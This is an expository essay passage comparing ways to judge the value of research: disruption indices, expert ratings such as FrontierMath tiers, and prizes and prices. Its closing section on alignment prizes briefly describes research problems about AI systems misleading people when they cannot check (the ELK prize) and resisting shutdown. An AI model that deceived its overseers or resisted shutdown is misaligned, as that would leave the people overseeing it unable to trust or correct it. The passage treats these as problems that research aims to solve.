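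Scoring disruption and consolidation separately corrects the other variants' assumption that a work becomes less disruptive as it becomes more consolidating. On the standard index, a paper with an n_i of 10, an n_j of 10 and an n_k of 100 scores 0, and one with values of 10, 100 and 10 scores −0.75. Scored separately, the two are equally disruptive, at 0.083, but the second is ten times as consolidating. Digital photography was both disruptive and consolidating, because it displaced chemical film while building on electronics. That may be another reason why the Kodak patent scored only 0.06.

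DI5 agreed with experts' judgements at least as well as the original index in most of the tests that Leibel and Bornmann reviewed, and often better. But all of these variants still depend on what the focal paper's authors chose to cite. Leaving out one famous predecessor can raise a paper's score considerably, and authors would have a reason to leave it out if they knew a committee would use the index.

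The most recent variant measures how long disruption lasts by checking whether later work displaced high-scoring papers in turn. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) covers its first large application. The study analysed more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 researchers with careers of over 40 years, Wang (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*. The chance of producing a persistently disruptive paper rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years. The researchers offer one possible explanation: senior scientists attract more citations, press coverage and funding, which would keep their papers visible regardless of the quality of the ideas. Sam Arts of KU Leuven, who did not take part, warned that a paper's survival in the citation network isn't the same as the lasting influence of its ideas.

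### Citations without a theory of citing

Larrègue and Gingras think that repairing the formula is a waste of effort, because refining an instrument that measures the wrong thing won't make it measure the right one. The index would measure disruption only if citing a paper without its references meant that the paper had overturned them, and nobody has shown that it does. Researchers cite to acknowledge work they relied on, but also to persuade readers or to signal which tradition they belong to. Sociologists still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim more than almost anyone else, and it isn't obvious that a new idea in sociology should have to displace them.

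Larrègue and Gingras take their most striking evidence from a 2026 *Science* study in which Cui and colleagues linked disruption to the age of a country's scientists. The study's chart labelled China, India, the United States and other large countries, but not the countries at the top. Larrègue and Gingras added the missing labels from the study's data. Iraq ranked first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India ranked 26th, at 34.3%, and China 66th, at 26.9%, although Chinese authors have almost the same average career length as authors in Iraq and Nigeria.

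The index scores Iraq and Nigeria highly, but nobody involved believes that they lead the world in scientific breakthroughs. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 1,836 publications each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may reflect the circumstances of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors replacing internationally known references with local ones. Small citation counts may also contribute, since a paper with three citations and obscure references easily scores above zero.

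The ranking is a somewhat unfair test of the index, because its threshold, a score just above zero, is very low. A ranking by the share of papers with both a high score and a reasonable number of citations might look quite different. But the threshold came from a study, published in a leading journal, that used it to draw conclusions about China and India. The example also shows that averaging can't remove an error shared by most papers from a country or a decade.

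Few breakthroughs also overturn earlier work. Wuestman and co-authors read 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's annual choice of breakthroughs. In 77% of them, the researchers answered a known question and agreed with existing theory. Only 11% challenged the literature, so even a perfect measure of displacement would miss most of these papers.

### What authors think of their own papers

If the index tracked important new work, researchers' most groundbreaking papers should score higher than their ordinary ones. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues tested this in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026) by surveying scientists at Norwegian institutions. They asked each scientist about three of their own papers from 2015 to 2018, one with many citations, one with a middling number and one with few. After removing reviews, uncited papers and papers with fewer than ten usable references, they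 had 1,214 papers by 459 scientists, who called 327 of them groundbreaking.

The study compared papers by the same author, so a general tendency to boast would not affect the result. It also adjusted for year, discipline, type of contribution and number of references. On the standard index, groundbreaking papers scored 0.0026 lower than the others. On DI5 they scored 0.0016 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 416 papers with the most complete data, the gap on the standard index widened to −0.0053, and the DI5 difference also turned negative. Versions of the index weighted by citations did no better, nor did versions without n_k.

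Scores in this sample were so close together that a difference of 0.0026, though it looks negligible, is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. There is therefore a modest association, and for the standard index it is in the wrong direction. The association became stronger when the data improved, so bad records are unlikely to explain it.

The survey also has weaknesses. It left "groundbreaking" undefined, and authors' answers followed how important and novel they thought their papers were. A paper can be both without giving others a new line of work, so the authors weren't judging exactly what the index is meant to capture. The scores used a five-year citation window, which may be too short for disruptive papers. But unlike Wu and colleagues' interviews, the survey covered ordinary papers, and the index failed on those. Leibel and colleagues advise against using either version to identify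 groundbreaking work in research evaluation.

### How much depends on the analyst

Two careful teams can get opposite answers from similar data because the index has so many variants and adjustments. Wu and colleagues found that small teams produce more disruptive papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for citation inflation and found that larger teams' papers were slightly more disruptive. The two studies also used different databases and citation windows, and only Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, so inflation might not be the reason they disagree.

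Leibel and Bornmann ran a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices instead of picking one. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 for which Web of Science had indexed every reference. They varied the version of the index, the citation window, the adjustments for citations and references, the treatment of extreme papers, and whether to compare each author only with themselves. This gave 320 statistical models.

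With Wu and colleagues' choices, the index fell by 0.024 standard deviations for each additional team member. With Petersen and colleagues' choices, it rose by 0.006. Both findings reappeared in the same clean data, so the contents of SciSciNet can't fully explain Petersen and colleagues' finding. Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant disadvantage for larger teams, 38 showed a significant advantage, and 60 showed neither. Switching from the standard index to DI5 moved the average result by 0.0077, more than the entire effect in Petersen and colleagues' model.

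Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, keeping those that compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citation counts and used a window of at least ten years. In 58 of the remaining 60 models, larger teams were significantly less disruptive, and the other two showed no clear effect. So Wu and colleagues were probably right about the direction. But the average effect was only 0.009 standard deviations per team member. A team of seven would score about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, whereas the gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth is about 30% of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that for practical purposes small and large teams contribute about equally.

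Discarding models also requires judgement, and someone else might have kept a different 60. Large teams appear more disruptive under Huang and Xie's version of the index, which was not among the five tested. The exercise assumes that at least one version of the index is valid. It measures how stable an answer is under different choices, but a stable answer might still describe citing habits.

### Uses that survive the criticism

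The index remains usable for comparing averages across large groups of papers from the same field and period, provided the analyst excludes papers with very few references or citations, adjusts for the length of reference lists, and checks that several variants of the index agree. Even then, as with team size, the difference may be too small to guide policy. Comparisons between decades are riskier. Studies that don't use citations make some decline in disruptiveness believable, but the index can't reliably measure its size. Rankings of countries need much more care than they have received, because countries differ in what their scientists cite and in how well databases cover their work.

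The evidence does not support judging a single paper by its score. Lin and colleagues have released scores for 49 million articles, so anyone can look one up, but a few citations can change a score substantially. In the Norwegian sample, the middle half of papers scored between −0.005 and 0. If 1,000 later papers enter the calculation and five of them cite the focal paper alone instead of with one of its references, the score rises by 0.01, twice the width of that range. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) quotes the bibliometrics researcher Vincent Larivière: "You should run away from single numbers all the time." A very high score on a widely cited paper with a complete reference list is still a good reason to read the papers that cite it.

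## The case for asking experts

Someone who knows the field has to read the papers behind a citation score. A specialist can notice things that a reference list doesn't show, such as whether a result answers the question people were asking. People who favour asking experts argue that only specialists can tell whether a result opens a field or fills a gap, and that the practical problem is turning their judgements into something others can use.

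Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems supports the first part of the argument. In December 2025, its researchers ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, on the 700 problems that a public database then listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of the agent's answers and found 63 of them technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial. Nine of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature, and one was almost identical to a problem from a 2012 selection test for Chinese high-school students. A proof checker might have confirmed all 63 correct answers, but it took people who knew the subject to identify the four that answered the intended question and had no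 solution found in the literature.

According to Feng and colleagues, for most mathematical results only a few experts can properly evaluate the novelty and significance. This is the best argument for asking those experts, though their small number is also the main practical difficulty.

### Tiers fixed in advance

An expert who knows that a machine has solved a problem may decide that the problem was easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to prevent this by collecting experts' judgements before the problems are solved. Its FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board reviewed. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, calls the set "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. Preregistering an experiment means publishing its plan before running it.

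Each problem belongs to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines roughly as follows:

| Tier | Standard |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme gives it priority. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good. Few people outside the subfield would pay much attention. |
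| Major advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. It could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one. It can praise an unexpectedly interesting solution later, but it would be disappointed to downgrade a problem that someone had just solved.

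The upper tiers are defined mainly by how many mathematicians would be interested. This makes "significance" more concrete, but it measures interest rather than use.

By the end of July 2026, the set had grown from 14 problems to 50, and AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If solutions by people who worked closely with AI are included, each of the three lower tiers now has at least one solved problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a moderately interesting problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a solid-result problem by finding an explicit description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object in number theory. In August, mathematicians working with AI solved a major-advance problem by finding a polynomial whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry,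 known as M23. In the breakthrough tier, Epoch AI withdrew the problem it had used as its example at launch, which was about untying knots, because its checking program could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

The M23 result also showed how hard it can be to assign credit. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans, because one author had said that nobody could sharply separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but AI did not solve on its own.

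The tiers cover only some kinds of mathematics. Every problem needs a program that can check a proposed answer, so the answer to most problems is a concrete object or an algorithm. Dan Romik, who is on the editorial board, points out that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would qualify as a problem but proving it would not. According to the launch announcement, the problems may not require "theory building", which is one of the more obvious ways to open a field. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) adds that nobody can know which problems need new theory until they are solved. A tier can therefore record how much mathematicians want an answer, but not whether they will be able to build on it.

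Thomas Bloom, another member of the board, also chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. He required that any solution be worthy of a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and interesting to many people in the field. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. By 29 October 2026, about two months after he made the list, Adamczewski and Bloom counted 17 of the 68 as solved. Relying on one expert avoids disagreement but makes the list depend on that person's taste.

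### Levels assigned afterwards

Most results don't answer a question from a prepared list, so someone has to rate them after they appear. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues proposed a grid for AI-assisted mathematics, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One axis records how much of the core mathematics came from AI, and the other records how significant the result is. They then placed their own results in the grid:

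| Significance | Mainly human | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | | | Three Erdős problems |
| 1: Minor novelty | | | One Erdős problem |
| 2: Publishable research | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| 3: Major advance | | | |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | | | |

These ratings were modest, even though people who rate their own work have a reason to be generous. The autonomous paper calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question. Feng and colleagues said they knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3.

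Level 2 is less useful than it looks. To avoid disputes about how to rank human research, it was deliberately made wide enough to hold the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential. As a result, a paper that starts a subfield and a paper that tidies up a special case could both be at level 2, and those are the papers we most need to tell apart.

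AI results soon exceeded all of these placements. After the unit-distance result in May, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture in July, a problem that Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results in OpenAI's October release to be at Fields Medal level. On 20 November, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Feng and colleagues gave the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of level 4, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly belongs at the same level. Alpöge's involvement may make that proof a collaboration rather than an autonomous result.

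The October release also exposed a weakness in the definition of level 3, which relies on publication in one of the five leading general journals. OpenAI put its 722 papers in an online repository instead, so level 3 cannot be applied directly to them until someone submits them to journals. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the papers, but this advice does not replace referees' reports on each paper.

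### Comparing works in pairs

Tiers and levels are coarse, and two works in the same tier may differ a great deal. In pairwise comparison, raters make finer judgements by saying how many times more valuable one work is than another. A program then combines their answers into a single scale.

NunoSempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They compared 15 documents, from a web forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The program sorted the documents as it went, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Sorting also saves time, since it takes at most about 45 comparisons instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair.

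Suppose a rater compares a blog post, a survey article and a theorem. She considers the survey 10 times as valuable as the post, the theorem 5 times as valuable as the survey, and the theorem 20 times as valuable as the post. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that the theorem is worth 50 posts. NunoSempere's method gives the post a value of 1 and takes the geometric mean of the different routes to the theorem:

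√(50 × 20) ≈ 32

The survey gets a value of 10 because the only other route to it goes up to the theorem and back down, and the method ignores such routes. But the theorem's value of 32 is only about 3 times the survey's, although the rater had said 5 times.

Ryan Carey suggested a more systematic solution in the discussion below the post. It places every work on a logarithmic scale, at the positions that minimize the squared error across all the answers. In this example, the survey gets a value of about 7.4 and the theorem about 27. Each of the three answers changes by the same factor, about 1.36, which measures how inconsistent the rater was.

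A more common approach asks only which work is better and infers the distance between them from how often each one wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard version, each work has a strength, and a work of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

a / (a + b)

A work of strength 3 should beat a work of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Comparison questions are easier to answer, but the model needs many more of them. If every rater prefers Shannon's paper to the forum comment, the answers can't show whether the paper is a hundred or a billion times better.

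NunoSempere had hoped to use the researchers' combined estimates as a common unit of research value, but the answers were too inconsistent. The six ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed much more about how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse estimated that the most valuable document was worth 5.1 orders of magnitude more than the least valuable, or about 126,000 times as much. For Gavin Leech, who later co-wrote the survey of OpenAI's release, the range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about four trillion times. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

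Individual raters also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which of his answers were used to calculate it.

Some of this was probably due to the question. Each researcher spent only an hour or two, and some were unsure whether "value" meant everything a work led to or only what would not have happened without it. Leech later defended a range of about 11 orders of magnitude by multiplying differences in readership, importance of the subject and number of new points. Linch Zhang, another of the raters, said he had little intuition for the effects of research unless he had thought hard about a particular case, because so much depends on whether specific consequences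 follow. His point applies especially to field-opening work.

### Judging ideas before and after the work

Experts can also judge a research idea before anyone has carried it out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested this in 2024 with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote new ideas, and others reviewed a mixture of those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

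In a follow-up study, the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper about it, which other experts then reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

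The experiment compared the same ideas before and after they were tried, so the drop can't have come from leaving the model's better ideas untested. The first reviewers apparently rewarded proposals that sounded original but had flaws that became clear only when someone tried them. The language models that produced the ideas are now old, so the study is weak evidence about what current systems can propose. It is better evidence about the reviewers, since it shows that specialists can misjudge an idea's novelty from a description alone. Those who read the finished papers still had to guess whether anyone would continue the work.

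### Whether experts agree, and for how long

How much experts agree depends on what they are judging. They usually agree on whether a proof is correct. In February 2026 Aletheia answered six of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own unpublished research. Feng and colleagues consulted between two and seven experts on each answer. Of the 24 verdicts, 22 were favourable, and both unfavourable ones concerned the same problem.

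Experts agree much less about how good an idea is. In the 2024 study, Si and his co-authors used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst ideas, then checked those choices against the other half. The two halves agreed about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bloom says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that members of the FrontierMath editorial board also differ in taste, and Litt admits that he doesn't care for some of the problems but is willing to defer to specialists.

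The most striking result in OpenAI's October release divided people in a different way. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has real part greater than 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented, but on its originality they quoted someone's "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper reporting the result presents the advance as making two existing methods compatible.

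These verdicts are compatible, because Santens was reacting to the theorem and the other comment was about the method. A single rating for "significance" would have hidden the difference. Leech and colleagues provided more information by rating significance, originality and follow-up work separately. They also noted that four other papers in the release already cited the result.

Experts can also disagree about originality after examining the same method. Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his own tricks in solving two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a distant field. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", but someone who doesn't count recombination as creative could accept his account of the method and still disagree.

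Verdicts also change. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* presented the result as moderately interesting. Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, expected a solution to be publishable and fairly likely to raise new questions. He planned to write up the AI's solution, possibly with further work prompted by its ideas. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it had not met the minimum standard. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem after an AI solved it, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right.

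The rule of choosing the lower tier was meant to prevent downgrades like these removals. They might suggest that experts think less of a problem once a machine has solved it, but a stricter definition could explain the hypergraph problem's removal equally well. The problem came from a 2019 paper, and the lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old. Either way, the removal doesn't show that Brian was wrong to judge that the solution would raise new questions, and his judgement is closer to what we want to know than the tier was.

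Predictions about AI have gone out of date even faster. In commentary written for the benchmark's July expansion, Romik correctly expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year. He also expected that any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. But the zeta function paper was 199 pages long, and by Leech and colleagues' count, counterexamples settled only 21% of the problems in the October release.

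Frank Calegari, a number theorist, had called the zeta result a strong intermediate one that nobody imagined anyone would prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks after the result was released, Alpöge's proof gave the stronger statement for the zeta function. The October paper also covers a large family of related functions, and mathematicians may still reuse its method, so an expert assessing it today would have to put more weight on those parts. Bloom advises readers to study the methods rather than the scorecard, and he expects the importance of some solutions to take years or decades to become clear.

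### Too few reviewers

Expert judgement is slow even when the experts agree. Feng and colleagues say that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year and that papers often exceed 100 pages. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, expects it to take months to check and digest the proofs of those problems alone.

In the latest round of First Proof (2026), 30 expert reviewers met for two days in October to grade five AI systems on ten problems, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its answers to all ten problems for $36, but the grading took 60 days of expert time for at most 50 answers, or more than a day for each. At that rate, reviewing OpenAI's 722 papers would take almost 900 reviewer-days. The true figure is probably far higher, because many of the papers are longer and have no human solution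 to compare them with. The First Proof reviewers also graded only correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and did not have to decide whether a result mattered.

Submissions to the STOC conference have doubled, which creates the same problem on a larger scale. If each paper gets three reviews, the 1,665 papers listed for 2027 need about 5,000 reviews, up from about 2,400. Besides asking for a video, the conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions and their authors' names public, and lets reviewers use AI.

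These rules move some of the work from reviewers to authors. A poor explanation gives the committee a quick reason for doubt, and authors who are publicly named risk their reputations. But an author can understand a minor result perfectly, so a good video doesn't show that the result is important. Letting reviewers use AI also saves time, but the more they rely on it, the less the verdict reflects the specialist judgement that the method requires.

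### What averaging can fix

Defenders of expert judgement reply that disagreement among experts is no reason to abandon it, because whoever collects the judgements can report the disagreement and average the judgements. Reporting the disagreement takes little effort and is clearly useful. Readers learn more from "five of seven experts considered the proof correct" than from "correct". A wide spread of opinions about significance is a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

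Averaging works if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose their estimates of a work's value typically miss the right answer by a factor of 10. The average of n estimates, taken on a logarithmic scale, will typically miss by a factor of

10^(1/√n)

With six experts that is about 2.6, a large improvement. Getting it down to 1.5 would take about 32 experts. Feng and colleagues write that only a handful of people in the world may be able to evaluate a solution to a given research problem. Averaging is therefore hardest to do for the specialised results that most need it.

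The experts must also be estimating the same thing. If one rater says that a theorem is worth 32 blog posts and another says 3,000, their geometric mean is about 310. That is a reasonable compromise if they only guessed differently, but it has no clear meaning if one was counting readers and the other was counting later theorems. NunoSempere proposed a version of the Delphi method in which experts make their own estimates consistent, explain them to each other, and then combine them. Discussion should at least reveal when two people are answering different questions. But it can also make the group follow its most persuasive or senior member, as Leech warned, so it helps to keep the original estimates.

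Neither averaging nor discussion removes an error that all the experts share. If every reviewer overrates proposals that sound original, a larger panel will give a more precise average with the same bias. The systematic flaws that Bowkis and colleagues see in human judgement on some alignment tasks would be errors of this kind. Detecting such an error requires comparing the experts' verdicts with something they didn't produce, as Si and colleagues did when they had people carry out the ideas.

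## The case for prizes and prices

Someone who pays for a result that turns out to be minor has lost the chance to spend that money elsewhere, while a reviewer who called it a major advance loses nothing. Supporters of prizes and prices therefore expect a payment to reflect a more careful judgement than a rating. A payer also has to decide exactly what counts as success and settle on one sum, whereas a panel of experts can report that its members disagree. How well the sum indicates field-opening value depends on how the payer arrived at it.

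### Sums named in advance

Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for solutions to hundreds of his problems and paid them out of his own pocket. According to Quanta Magazine, the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult, though the magazine's *Cash for Math* gives difficulty alone as the basis. Ronald Graham, who managed the prize fund after Erdős died in 1996, recalled that Erdős would think about a problem for a while, fail to solve it, and guess that it was worth $25 or possibly $100. So the amount was mainly one very experienced mathematician's estimate of how hard other people would find the problem.

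Sometimes a hard problem also opened a field. In 1974 Erdős paid his first large prize, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi, who had proved that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Szemerédi's work on the problem led to the regularity lemma, a way of dividing any large network into parts whose connections look almost random. Researchers in combinatorics and computer science have used the lemma ever since, and Szemerédi later won the Abel Prize for work that grew mainly out of his solution.

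But the prize amounts don't reflect what the results led to. Terence Tao and four other mathematicians shared $10,000 for proofs about gaps between consecutive prime numbers, ten times what Szemerédi got. Graham said Erdős had thought that offer a bit rash. The prize for the unit-distance conjecture was only $500, though its disproof quickly helped mathematicians with other problems.

A prize named in advance also has to be all or nothing. Erdős offered $500 for the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points in a plane guarantee a convex polygon with a given number of sides. When a new result came very close to the exact conjecture, Graham wanted to reward it but worried that he wouldn't know where to draw the line afterwards. An expert could have rated the near-proof highly. The prize would go to an old method that finishes a problem rather than a new method that almost solves it,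 even though the new method may well be more useful to other researchers.

### The Clay rules and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute created a $7 million fund for seven classic unsolved problems, with $1 million for each and no time limit. Because the prizes are equal, we can't use them to judge which problem matters most. The institute instead applies its judgement through the requirements it sets for paying a prize.

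The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, survive at least two years of examination, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider the number and quality of the independent publications and conferences that discuss the solution and of the awards it has won. If the institute then decides the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The institute also checks whether the solution depends crucially on insights someone else published earlier, and it can include that person in the award.

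That last provision could matter for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations "blow up". Scientific American judged the problem solved as written, but perhaps not as many experts had imagined. The method depends on an external force acting on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows, and may not work without one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. If he is right, the ideas that opened the way to OpenAI's answer came from these two mathematicians.

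The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying it does not intend to claim the prize. This may make little difference, because the institute does not accept claims. It watches for solutions itself and expects a plausible one to be "effectively unmissable".

The prize for the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November, is further from being paid. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge posted the proof on his personal website in a formal programming language, not as a traditional paper. The two-year wait begins only when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof, so the institute could not pay before December 2028 even if a journal published it now. The institute may relax its conditions for the outlet if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, which should be easy to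 do for a machine-checked proof. The rules contain no similar exception to the two-year wait or the requirement of general acceptance.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute concedes that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that their principles, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold. This means the institute won't pay for a correct proof until mathematicians have understood and accepted it.

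The only Millennium Prize awarded so far followed a similar process. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians wrote long accounts filling in the details. The institute offered him the money in 2010, but he declined it.

### Payment after the fact

In retroactive funding, a funder pays for work after it is done, when it is possible to see whether anyone used the result. Optimism, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency network, distributed $1 million among 58 projects this way in 2021. In a larger round two years later, each voter proposed a payment for each project they assessed. The organisers took the median for each project and scaled the medians to fit a fixed pot. The payments therefore show how voters ranked the projects against each other, but the absolute amounts depend on the size of the pot.

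Researchers still need money before their work has proved its value. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on a piece of work, which an investor can buy early and sell to a retroactive funder later. Suppose an investor expects a funder to pay $100,000 for a new alignment method if other laboratories adopt it, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. She would break even on average by paying $20,000 for the certificate. An outsider who sees only that price can't distinguish the method from a result certain to be worth $20,000, because the price combines the value of success with its probability.

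The economist Michael Kremer worked out a way to get a price from people with more at stake. A patent rewards an inventor with a monopoly, which keeps prices high and makes it harder for others to build on the invention. In 1998 Kremer proposed that governments buy patents and release them to the public, using an auction to set the price:

1. An inventor volunteers a patent, and companies that know the industry submit sealed bids for it.
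2. The government takes the auction price as an estimate of what the patent is worth to a private owner.
3. It multiplies that price by a fixed markup, perhaps two, because the public usually gains more from an invention than its owner can earn.
4. The inventor can accept this offer or keep the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free for anyone to use. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

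The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government released every patent, bidders could name any figure without risk. With a one-in-ten chance of having to buy, a company that bids $50 million for a patent it values at $10 million risks overpaying. Kremer's historical model was the French government's 1839 purchase of the rights to the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. The government released the process, and other people soon improved it.

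Patent auctions are probably the best argument for prices over ratings, because bidders use their own money and private knowledge. But they bid based on what they could earn by excluding others from the invention. A theorem or a new way of measuring deception in AI systems would attract low bids or none, because no one can charge for using it. The scheme also applies the same markup to every patent. If two patents each fetch $10 million at auction, the government offers $20 million for each, even if one is a slightly better drug and the other gives researchers a new class of drugs to study. Field-opening inventions are likely to have a larger share of their value that the owner can't capture, so the scheme would underpay for them.

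### Nobel discoveries as a yardstick

Past prizes can also supply a fixed set of acclaimed work to compare. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, used Nobel Prizes this way in a 2018 Atlantic article about whether science was producing more as its budgets grew. They asked 93 physicists from leading universities which of two Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the afterglow of the Big Bang, was the more important contribution to scientific understanding.

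The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen grouped the discoveries by the decade of the work, not the year of the prize. A decade's score was the probability that a physicist preferred one of its discoveries to one from another decade. Scores peaked in the 1910s to the 1930s and were lower afterward. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine showed at most a small improvement in later decades. Since spending on science and the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each breakthrough now takes far more money and scientists.

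The design doesn't require anyone to put a number on a discovery, and the Nobel committees have already removed everything obscure. But the physicists judged importance, and an important discovery may consolidate earlier work rather than open a field, as Ketterle's condensate shows. They had also learned physics from textbooks built on quantum mechanics, which biased them towards the decades that produced it. Discoveries from the 1980s had had less time to become the basis of later work. Judges could compare the Riemann proof with older results in the same way, but they would be weighing a few weeks of guesses about the proof against decades of known consequences.

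### What alignment prizes have paid for

Alignment prizes began with problems that nobody knew how to solve, so their organisers couldn't just wait for an answer. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera, a system that knows about the theft should report it instead of describing what the camera shows.

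ARC asked for a training strategy that its researchers couldn't defeat by describing a situation where the system would still mislead people. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. None of the winners solved the problem, but ARC paid for partial ideas that suggested a new approach. It also explained how the main families of winning proposals could fail.

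The AI Alignment Awards paid for partial ideas too. The organisers asked for work on how to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, and how to design one that doesn't resist being shut down. They offered up to $100,000 for exceptional entries but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. In 2023 they gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. One went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued that a system with certain gaps in its preferences might not resist shutdown. He has since developed the idea in further papers.

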